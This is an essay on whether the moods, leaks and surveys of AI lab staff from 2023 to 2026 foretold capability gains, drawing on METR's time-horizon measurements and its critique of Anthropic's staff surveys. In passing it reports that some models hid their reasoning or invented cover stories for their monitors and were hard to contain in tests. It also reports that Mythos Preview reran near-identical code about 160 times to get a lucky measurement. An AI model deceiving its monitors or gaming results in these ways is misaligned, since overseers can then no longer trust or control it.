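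It is also unclear how unusual the optimism was. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January that AI would be better than humans at almost everything within two or three years, the journalist Kevin Roose said that such timelines were "not unusual *at all* among AI insiders". If Roose was right, outsiders may partly have been noticing what many staff had believed for some time.

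Ruthenis was slightly inclined to think that OpenAI had orchestrated the whole episode, because the rumours, the protein story and the Axios article all came within about three days. But he also made a good argument against this, which is that a company making extraordinary progress would hardly need anonymous accounts to hint at it. Coincidence and opportunism explain the timing well enough. He also passed on a worry of Eliezer Yudkowsky's that applies whoever was behind the accounts. After enough false alarms, people will ignore a real whistleblower who posts anonymously, as a frightened employee would be most likely to do.

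### What followed

OpenAI soon released some of the "very cool stuff". Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, came out before the end of January, and Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, followed in early February. In the Axios article, an unnamed insider had praised the ability "to do deep research at a scale and scope we haven't seen". That person may well have known about the product, but ordinary readers could not have recognised the hint. Deep Research could do something like one of the tasks Axios had imagined, compiling findings from many sources, but neither product was the "true replacement for human workers" that Axios had described.

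The o3 results later looked less impressive. In January it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to many of its problems and solutions. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, that the company had not trained o3 on the problems and had looked at its score only after choosing the final version. When OpenAI released o3 in April, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested it and got about 10%, compared with 25% in December. The comparison is not exact, because the released model was not the version OpenAI had demonstrated and the set of problems had changed. The public o3 still scored far above earlier models, but anyone who expected it to match the December demonstration was too optimistic.

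In July, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top competition for school students. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and Google DeepMind's system got the same score. The result resembles the breakthrough that the euphoric staff had expected, especially since proofs are much harder to check than numerical answers. It was a step towards the wider transfer of skills that Gwern had been waiting for.

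The mood in January could hardly have been about OpenAI's gold medal result at the International Math Olympiad, however. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), a three-person team at OpenAI began its push for the competition only a few months beforehand. One of the three, Sheryl Hsu, recalled that it was "pretty exciting" when a long internal test made her think gold might be within reach. Her excitement did precede a real advance, but few people shared it. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes Brown as saying that people at a frontier lab usually know what is possible months before anyone else. But this result used recently developed techniques and surprised even many researchers at OpenAI.

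Some outsiders had already expected a gold medal around this time. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 21 forecasters answered *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), and their median guess was December 2025. A publicly available model is a harder target than an experimental one. Other outsiders were less sure, and traders on one prediction market put the chance of gold that year at only about 40% shortly before the announcement.

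GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, disappointed many users. It did not include the techniques behind the olympiad result. By the end of the year, Transformer joked that "imminent AGI" had gone out of fashion. Anyone judging by the public mood would have concluded that January's optimists had been wrong.

But METR's measurements suggested that progress was speeding up. In March 2025, METR put the time horizon of the best models at about an hour. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives METR's figures for later models as 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the rate METR had estimated earlier, the best models would have reached only about 2 hours 20 minutes by November. The Opus 4.5 figure is very uncertain, ranging from under two hours to more than 20, so on its own it doesn't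 rule out the slower trend.

But the faster growth continued. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. It calculated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or every 109 days on the old tasks. The slower rate is about tenfold growth a year, up from about threefold before 2024. *METR Time Horizons* also gives the tenfold figure. Later in 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, close to the 109-day estimate. The people at OpenAI who felt in January 2025 that progress was unusually fast and would stay fast were right.

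### Did the mood add anything?

They were right about a trend that had already begun. METR dates the faster growth from 2024, so publicly available models were already following it before anyone sounded euphoric. Outsiders couldn't look this up in January because METR didn't publish its time horizons until March, but they could see other signs. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 in September and demonstrated o3 in December, which raised the FrontierMath score from almost nothing to 25%. In the discussion of *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a commenter noted that METR seemed to think the models' ability to work independently was improving faster than it had expected.

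Outsiders did not know whether more jumps like the one from o1 to o3 would follow, and public forecasters reacted cautiously. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the launch of o3 brought Metaculus's forecast for strong AGI forward by only about a year, to mid-2031, and a similar forecast on the site Manifold moved from 2030 to 2029. Both had already been fluctuating by about that much. Todd's forecasts early that year were also too cautious. Anyone who took the staff's optimism as a reason to lean towards the faster trend would have made better forecasts that year.

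Still, the mood should not have been a very strong reason to expect further progress. Staff who had watched o3 improve had better evidence than outsiders that this kind of training was still working in January, but they could not know that it would later work for written proofs, because the techniques for that did not exist yet. Gwern, who followed the mood more closely than almost anyone and had the best explanation for it, still thought that o3 might be a one-off.

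The mood also didn't help outsiders predict what would happen or when. They could not have inferred from it that the next products would be a browser agent and a research tool, that the public o3 would fall short of its demonstration, or that the year's most striking result would come in July from a project that had not yet started. The more precise claims about a coming breakthrough appeared in the Axios article and the anonymous posts, and they turned out to be wrong. The mood could have made a careful outsider somewhat more confident that fast progress would continue, but o3's scores, published a month earlier, would already have justified most of that change.

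## Other episodes of excitement, gloom and alarm, 2023 to 2026

January 2025 was one of several times when the feelings of AI company staff became news. Reporters also wrote about excitement and fear inside OpenAI in late 2023, disappointment at three companies a year later, high hopes for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and alarm in the second half of 2026. What the staff had seen ranged from a finished model with poor test scores to little more than a promising method.

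### Q* and the letter to the board

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned four days later. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) then reported that several researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of an AI discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and had not seen the letter. One of them said that some at OpenAI thought a project called Q* could be a breakthrough in the search for AGI.

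The researchers had seen a modest result. Given a great deal of computing power, the new model solved maths problems at the level of grade-school students. According to the source, this success made researchers very optimistic about what the model would do later. Altman sounded excited too. The day before he lost his job, he told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room for a discovery, for the fourth time in OpenAI's history. He didn't say what it was.

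Other sources soon disputed the most alarming part of the story. According to 9to5Mac, a source told The Verge that the board never received a letter about such a breakthrough. Two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger the same, and said it was unclear whether anyone had written one (*OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough*, 2023). Before the Reuters story appeared, a source had told Axios that no massive leap in capability had prompted the firing, and that the directors had gradually stopped trusting Altman (*What OpenAI's board was thinking*, 2023). Later testimony supports this account. RTÉ reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time of the firing, told a court in 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman.

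Q* itself was real. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter* quoted an article in The Atlantic, in which two sources who knew the project confirmed that OpenAI was applying the algorithm to maths problems. Unlike some of their colleagues, the sources doubted that it was impressive enough to frighten anyone. From this and Altman's evasive answers, the commenter concluded that something like Q* probably existed and that staff were optimistic about it in the long run, but correctly predicted that it would have no massive short-term effects.

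For months, Q* led to nothing the public could use. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) noted in July that eight months had passed, that OpenAI's latest product was GPT-4o, and that human reasoning "remains somewhere on the horizon". Anyone who had set a deadline of six or eight months would have counted the excitement as a false alarm.

But better evidence also appeared that month. Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q*. Earlier that year, two people had seen demonstrations of a model that staff said was Q*. It answered science and maths questions that no commercial model could. Four others had heard OpenAI tell developers and other outsiders that it was about to release technology with far better reasoning. The talk was accurate, although OpenAI had a financial reason to encourage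 it. According to Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business*, researchers hoped to launch Strawberry as soon as that fall, while the company was looking for more capital.

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. The company reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult exam for American high school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. It was also the first model to beat experts with PhDs on a benchmark of science questions. The preview version that customers could try that day solved only about 45% of the AIME problems. Even so, o1 was a breakthrough by most standards.

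The ten-month secret that Buck describes was only partly kept. Outsiders knew almost from the start that the project existed, that it worked on maths, and that some staff had high hopes for it. They could have guessed from the maths what kind of model was coming, though not when, whereas the reported fear would have led them to expect something much bigger and sooner. Even people who knew the project well disagreed about how much it mattered.

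### Disappointment with bigger models

By November 2024, the leaks from AI companies had turned gloomy. Three news organisations published similar stories within about a week. The first, published by The Information and quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, was about Orion, the model OpenAI was training as its next big step after GPT-4. Employees who had tried Orion said it was better than earlier models, but the improvement was far smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and one said it might be no better at coding.

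Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, in a story that NDTV ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. Three people said Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Another source said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better on tests than the previous version, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost. In *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) of Reuters cited three sources who described delays and "disappointing outcomes" at major labs. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told them on the record that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

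The staff had good reasons to be disappointed. OpenAI had finished an initial round of training Orion in September, and by late summer employees had seen it do badly on coding questions it hadn't been trained on. They suggested this was because the companies were running short of good new training data, including code. These reports were better sourced than the Q* story, which had rested on two people at one company and a letter nobody could produce. The reports came from several people at three companies, who described particular failures and had no obvious commercial reason to invent them.

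Many outsiders concluded that AI progress as a whole was slowing down. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the start-up Hugging Face, told Bloomberg that the AGI bubble was "bursting a little bit". On November 26, Sparks (2024) wrote in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, published on a Georgetown University website, of mounting evidence that the era of explosive AI growth might be ending.

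OpenAI demonstrated o3 less than four weeks later. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize, which runs the test, called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The o1 models had scored between 25% and 32%, according to a chart in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

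The staff were disappointed by pretraining, whereas o3 owed its gains to reinforcement learning and to spending more compute on each question, so they had not been wrong. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that OpenAI had announced o1 just before the reports of trouble with pretraining, so outsiders already knew about the method that would produce the next gains. Hu and Tong's article covered both the trouble and the new method. A dozen scientists, researchers and investors told them that the techniques behind o1 could reshape competition between the companies, and five people said that rivals were developing their own versions. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, had said in October that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit". Someone who read only about the disappointment would have become too pessimistic, even if everything they read was true.

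Altman responded to the stories by posting "There is no wall." He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right about AI progress overall, even though the testers' gloom about Orion was justified. *Platformer* pointed out that many of Anthropic's staff worry that AI is moving too fast, so if progress were slowing, they might be relieved and would probably say so. The absence of such relief was some evidence that progress was not slowing.

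Gloom also depends on what people had hoped for, so a model can disappoint its builders and still be the best available. The day after Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini was below expectations, an experimental Gemini model debuted at the top of a popular public leaderboard, though it may not have been the same version.

The pretraining record that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggests that staff were right about pretraining for some 15 months after the leaks, until pretraining began to improve faster in February 2026. The gloom in late 2024 was therefore a good guide to pretraining at OpenAI for the following year, but a poor one to AI progress over the following month.

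### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Orion is also a good example of early excitement that came to little. In May 2024, according to The Information, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected it to be significantly better than the company's previous flagship model. Researchers were still training Orion then, so he could not have tried the finished model. His confidence probably came from the success of scaling in each earlier generation.

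Shortly before OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman wrote on Twitter that the model was giving discerning testers more of a "feel the AGI" moment than he had expected. Some users liked its writing and conversational style. But by OpenAI's figures, it solved only about 37% of the AIME problems, half as many as o1, an earlier model that cost much less to run. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API that July.

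The employees who had complained about Orion in November therefore gave outsiders a better idea of GPT-4.5 than Altman did. They had compared the model with its predecessors on particular tasks, such as coding. In May 2024 Altman had said what he expected, and just before the launch he gave his impression of how testers felt.

The praise for GPT-5 is harder to score. In July 2025, Altman said on a podcast that the model had immediately answered a question he couldn't, and that he had felt useless beside it. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Many users were disappointed, but some of their complaints had little to do with how capable the model was. OpenAI had removed older models that people were attached to, and on the first day a fault in the system that chooses between quick and slower answers made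 GPT-5 seem less intelligent than it was.

GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes gives a fairer comparison. If the best model's time horizon had doubled every seven months, as METR estimated in the spring, it would have reached about 1 hour 40 minutes by August, or roughly 2 hours 40 minutes at the faster rate METR found later. GPT-5's was between the two, somewhat closer to the faster trend.

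Staff who praised GPT-5 had seen a real improvement, but it wasn't much larger than an outsider could have predicted from recent progress. The launch post is easier to defend if one compares GPT-5 with GPT-4, from 2023, than with o3, which OpenAI had released in April. Anyone who expected a breakthrough because of the praise would have been disappointed in August, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that progress had stopped, as was clear by the end of the year.

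### The alarm of 2026

In August 2026, staff morale at the frontier companies seemed to be low, and well-known people were leaving. *The Lab Vibepocalypse* lists, among others, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's former chief operating officer, and Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, two of Google's most celebrated engineers. The writer suspected that some of these departures showed a degree of scepticism about AI progress, since those leaving knew how much progress their employers were making. But Dean and Ghemawat had left to start a company building AI that improves itself, so they almost certainly expected AI to keep advancing, though they may have thought Google wasn't the best place to work on it.

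The newsletter also gives several reasons for the low mood that had nothing to do with new capabilities. A security incident involving Hugging Face had drawn attention to the risks of powerful models, some members of Congress wanted Altman and Amodei to testify under oath, and the press was becoming more hostile. An outsider could not have told from low morale alone whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

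The warnings in September were more specific. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that the rush to "self-improving superintelligence" was "gambling with our lives" (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, said Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible lab. That month, Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making its models safe, wrote on Twitter that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Both implied that progress was fast, but neither named a result that outsiders could look for later.

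By October, researchers were pressuring their executives. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition on "pacing the frontier", and that several of Coxon's former colleagues had endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. At OpenAI, researchers had openly criticised a pro-AI political group, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give the group another $25 million. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company ultimately based its policy positions on what it saw in its own technology and how quickly that technology was advancing.

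A thousand signatures make it less likely that the alarm came from a few unusual people. But we can't infer from them what the signers had seen, because someone could support slower development without knowing about any unreleased model. The risk they took by speaking out is also hard to judge. Curi describes top researchers as so scarce that they can criticise their employers with little fear. But most signers were presumably easier to replace, and OpenAI had just fired three employees, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

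On November 24, Mills published the report that drew on more than two dozen sources. They said rapid advances in reasoning had made the newest models hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

The Riemann proof had come out four days earlier. Only some of the alarm had appeared before that:

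| Date in 2026 | Sign of staff mood | Time from the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| August | Low morale and departures | About three months before |
| September 9 | News of Coxon's resignation | Ten weeks before |
| October 2 | News of the petition and pressure on executives | Seven weeks before |
| November 24 | Mills's report | Four days after |

Mills's report cites the proof as a public example of what unreleased models can do, so it could not have helped anyone predict the proof. It also came out two days after OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and links to the post containing it. For these results, the report is a coincident or even a lagging indicator. It could still turn out to be a leading indicator for whatever the companies release in 2027.

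The warnings of September and October did come first, and an outsider who took them as a sign of an unusually eventful autumn would have been right. But the outsider may not have needed the warnings to expect one. In August, *The Lab Vibepocalypse* had already mentioned "progress on Riemann" in passing as an example of how far AI had come, and by October AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

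Published measurements disagree about whether progress in 2026 departed from its earlier trend. The strongest evidence that it did is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. METR's analysis dates the change to February, so OpenAI's staff could have been watching it for half a year before morale made the news. METR also found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But time horizons were still doubling at close to the rapid rate METR had already measured for 2024 and 2025, so by that measure progress was no faster than the public trend implied.

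The speed of AI progress therefore justified the alarm, and some of the staff probably had private evidence for it. But many who spoke up were worried mainly about control. They might have been just as alarmed if the models had improved as expected while safety methods fell behind. An outsider trying to predict capabilities should give such alarm less weight than someone trying to judge how dangerous the models are.

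### Surprise and cheerfulness

Hunter Lightman, a researcher at OpenAI, had spent most of two and a half years trying to make models better at maths when o1 began to work. He told Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, a podcast recorded after o1's release, that one new model had scored higher on the team's maths tests than any system they had built specially for the purpose. In its working, he saw that it went back and tried another approach when it got stuck. He had not expected this from a model that writes by predicting one piece of text after another. He remembered thinking that something was coming together that he hadn't thought would, "and I need to update".

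This kind of surprise should count for more than ordinary cheerfulness. Staff are often cheerful about a product they are about to launch, whether or not it is a breakthrough, so their cheerfulness is barely evidence of one. But people inside AI companies usually expect at least as much progress as the public trend implies, so a result good enough to surprise them has probably beaten the trend too. The shocked researchers in Mills's article fit this pattern, as do those surprised by OpenAI's gold medal result in 2025.

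Unpleasant surprises are also informative. The employees who tested Orion had expected a much better model, and their disappointment was a good predictor of how GPT-4.5 turned out.

Surprise alone is still not a reliable signal, because it depends on what the person believed beforehand. Noam Brown had been more confident than Lightman from the start that something like o1 would work, so the same results probably gave him less reason to change his mind. A newly hired engineer who has never seen an unreleased model may be amazed by an ordinary one. Altman said he was surprised by how testers reacted to GPT-4.5, which was no breakthrough, but he gave no test result that had exceeded a forecast. A report of surprise is most useful when it includes what the person expected, what happened instead, and why they were in a position to know.

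Outsiders also tend to hear about excitement inside labs late. Lightman told his story when anyone could already use o1, and Mills's readers learned of the researchers' shock after the Riemann proof was public. The 2023 Reuters source did speak early, but gave a much less specific account, describing researchers as optimistic.

### Excitement that came to nothing

These episodes are a biased sample, because the times when excitement led nowhere are harder to find. People still talk about Q* largely because o1 followed it, and they remember the gloom of November 2024 because o3 arrived so soon afterwards. If Q* had failed, it would now be a minor detail in the story of Altman's firing. The warnings of September 2026 also look more prescient because of what happened in November.

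Some dead ends come up in passing in the Sequoia Capital podcast. Ilge Akkaya, another researcher on o1, had joined OpenAI's robotics team because she thought robotics was the way to AGI. The work ran into obstacles, and she said she had been wrong about the path several times since joining the company. Brown recalled that years of research had gone into o1 and that much of it "didn't actually pan out". Researchers were presumably excited about at least some of this work, but no reporter wrote about it.

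Brown also described a much larger wave of enthusiasm, for deep reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaGo. AI researchers were very excited about it from about 2015 to 2019, when he was a doctoral student. Many lost faith in it when GPT-3 and other large language models succeeded without it, but it later turned out to be essential to o1. The excitement would have seemed mistaken in 2021 and only early in 2024. Without a deadline set in advance, almost any excitement about AI can eventually be counted as correct. Q* has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it looked like a failure after eight months and a success after ten.

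Orion came to little, and Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic never released, came to even less. The independent researcher Simon Willison told Bloomberg that 3.5 Opus was "the one everyone was excited about". That excitement was mostly among outsiders, but Anthropic had announced the model and evidently expected it to be worth waiting for.

The missing cases could greatly change the result. Suppose staff become excited about ten research directions, two of them lead to breakthroughs, and reporters write about those two and one other. A reader of the news would conclude that excited staff are right two times out of three, when the true rate is one in five. Nobody knows the real numbers for any AI company. To estimate them, someone would have to ask the same staff the same questions at regular intervals, including in months when nothing remarkable happened.

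## Surveys of lab staff as evidence about AI capabilities

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic repeatedly asked its technical staff what its models could do and how much they helped, and it published the answers. These surveys come close to measuring mood, although that wasn't their purpose. Surveys have a clear advantage over posts and leaks because the company decides whom to ask, so it also hears from people who would never have told a friend or a reporter anything. But those people can still misjudge a model, and how the company asks can affect their answers.

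### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic's safety policy requires extra precautions once a model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company, because AI might then start to speed up its own development. Anthropic used to show that a model was below this threshold by giving it automatically scored research tasks. If the model failed, it clearly couldn't do the whole job.

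By early 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests. One test required the model to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic considered a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

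Once a model passes, the test can no longer rule out that it could do a researcher's job. But a pass doesn't prove that it could, because the job involves vague problems that last for weeks. Anthropic therefore asked the people who were using the model at work, and thought that studying real work might eventually be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6, given better scaffolding and tools, was more than 50% likely to become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time the company included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about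 it.

Eleven of the 16 respondents said a replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. So nearly a third initially put the model at or near the threshold.

Anthropic then contacted these five directly. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, for example that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, and it based its decision mainly on this result. It admitted that the case that the model fell short was weaker than for any previous model, and that models in the near future would probably meet the threshold.

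The staff's comments were more informative than the headline result. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, since with some guidance it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day. But it lost track of large codebases, struggled to revise plans based on new information, and often missed simple solutions.

No one surveyed thought Opus 4.6 was a bigger improvement on Opus 4.5 than Opus 4.5 had been on Sonnet 4.5. This is probably the survey's most useful answer for spotting a breakthrough, because it compares the model with the recent trend and doesn't depend on each person's idea of what an entry-level researcher does.

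### METR's objections

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report that relied on this survey. It released two versions, the original and an update that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but Anthropic didn't do so or remove anything.

METR's most serious objection, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at one in a million. If all 16 staff had privately thought the threshold had a 40% chance of being crossed by the spring, Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people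 write in any percentage.

METR also thought the framing might have encouraged low answers. Anthropic had named the survey after the safety level in question and told staff at the top of the form that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The table with the crucial question was labeled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor problem and didn't think mentioning the survey's purpose was inappropriate.

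The follow-up messages worried METR too, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed anyone hard, though it had only read summaries of the exchanges. But even tactful follow-ups would have corrected mistakes in only one direction. If one of the 11 who said "unlikely" had been imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic meant, the follow-ups would not have caught the mistake.

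One of the five had never directly answered the question again. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted them as a no. METR wrote that the accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one who hadn't given a direct answer.

Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all of them had immediately said no, as many as 17% of the technical staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

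METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It relied mostly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a whole field of research. This is good evidence about risk, but much of it became available only after the release, too late to be an early sign of what the model could do.

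METR also pointed out that the survey question could miss an enormous acceleration in progress. Even if progress sped up because AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, staff could truthfully say that the model hadn't replaced a researcher as long as people still chose the direction of the research.

METR suggested that Anthropic report other measures that would give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency (the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance) and spending on the inputs to AI research. A company can track these figures every month without relying on anyone's impressions, and they can change well before a finished model exists. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which staff could watch for months before the public saw it, is a similar measure.

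### What later system cards did

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar survey of 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos. The table compares their answers with the answers the Opus 4.6 group gave before the follow-ups.

| Could the model replace an entry-level researcher? | Opus 4.6 (16 staff) | Mythos Preview (18 staff) |
|---|---|---|
| It already can | 2 | 1 |
| Likely, or an even chance, within three months | 3 | 4 |
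| Everyone else | 11 | 13 |

This time the company didn't question anyone further, though it suspected that doing so would have brought the numbers down again.

The answers hardly changed between the two models, yet Mythos Preview was a much bigger advance. On the AECI benchmark index, Anthropic's models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one splits the trend. Anthropic said the gains were above the previous trend and attributed them to human research. Anyone relying on the replacement question would have missed the acceleration. With so few respondents, only a very large change in opinion would have stood out. The question also covers only one threshold, so a model can improve a lot without changing anyone's answer.

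The survey now played a smaller part in the decision. Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to staff and watched how they worked with the model. The company more or less conceded that outsiders can't check this impression, so it also published examples of the model's failures, which readers can compare with what a competent researcher would do. In one, a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, trying to get a lucky measurement.

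Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has no separate heading for the staff survey, though its chapter on AI research has headings for the model's shortcomings, examples of internal use, the AECI, measures of research acceleration and outside testing. Anthropic concluded that the model was still well below the company's human engineers and that its abilities were on the expected trend. METR's tests were consistent with this.

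### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

METR doubted the survey partly because of an experiment it had run in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on code they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower.

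The gap was 40 percentage points, and the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect. They were judging work they had just done themselves, not guessing about a future model or someone else's job. An engineer who says that a new model has doubled their output is making the same kind of judgement, usually without a control group.

The result may not apply fully to AI company staff. Kwa thinks the slowdown was partly due to inexperience with AI, which is hardly a problem at Anthropic, and the tools have improved greatly since early 2025. These are reasons to expect that AI now helps, but they don't show that people have become better at judging how much it helps.

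Anthropic replied more specifically to METR in a study of its own workforce. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said on average that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. Anthropic argued that METR's developers had struggled with the kinds of task that Anthropic's staff do themselves, such as those that require extensive knowledge of a codebase. The staff might therefore have been getting real gains by choosing well which tasks to give Claude.

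That is plausible, and the company had some evidence besides people's impressions. After it adopted Claude Code, its coding tool, engineers merged 67% more code changes each day. But a count of changes doesn't measure how useful they were. Staff estimated that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their work with Claude, which included small fixes and optional tools. Some people also spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work.

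METR ran a second trial in late 2025, but according to Kwa, developers now like working with AI too much for a randomised trial to measure what they gain from it. Their reluctance to work without AI suggests that it is useful, or at least that it makes the work more pleasant.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how many times longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how many times more their work was worth with AI (value). The median answer was 3 for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on how METR worded the question.

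AI's effect on the speed of work can differ from its effect on the value of work because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a small website with AI. Without AI, the site would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours. If AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours of work, the week's output would have taken 156 hours without it, so the speed gain is 156 ÷ 40, or 3.9. But the person would never have spent 120 hours on this website, and it may be worth very little to them. They could honestly report that AI had made them almost four times as fast when their work was barely more valuable.

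The value estimates may also be too high. METR examined seven people who had answered at least ten on two or more of the value questions. It could find public results for only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that its employees knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for it, but says they may have corrected too much or do different work. The sample wasn't representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI.

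### The fourfold claim about Claude Mythos

The best-known survey of lab staff concerned Mythos Preview. In the April system card, Anthropic wrote that technical staff estimated their productivity gain over working without AI at about fourfold on average. The company said it took this estimate seriously and that it matched its own experience. But it also said that overall AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, because researchers need computing power as well as time. It thought the productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace of progress.

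In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complained that nobody outside the company could tell what "4x more productive" meant. It might mean that AI helps as much as making every employee work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. It might also mean that AI helps as much as having four times as many employees, which would be much less help, or that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. His rough guess for the speedup in the first sense was 1.55, and he believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

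If Greenblatt had believed that staff were really working as if they were four times as fast, he would have shortened his median estimate of the time until AI automates coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

He also disputed Anthropic's claim that it would take a productivity gain of around 40 to double the pace of progress. He assumes that research output is proportional to

labour speed^0.55 × computing power^0.45

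If employees work four times as fast with the same computing power, research output rises by a factor of about 2.15. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so total progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would require employees to work a little over five times as fast. He is unsure of the exponents in this calculation, but the difference between five and 40 suggests that he and Anthropic meant different things by productivity. He would accept the company's figure if the survey mostly captured "vibes" and Anthropic said so.

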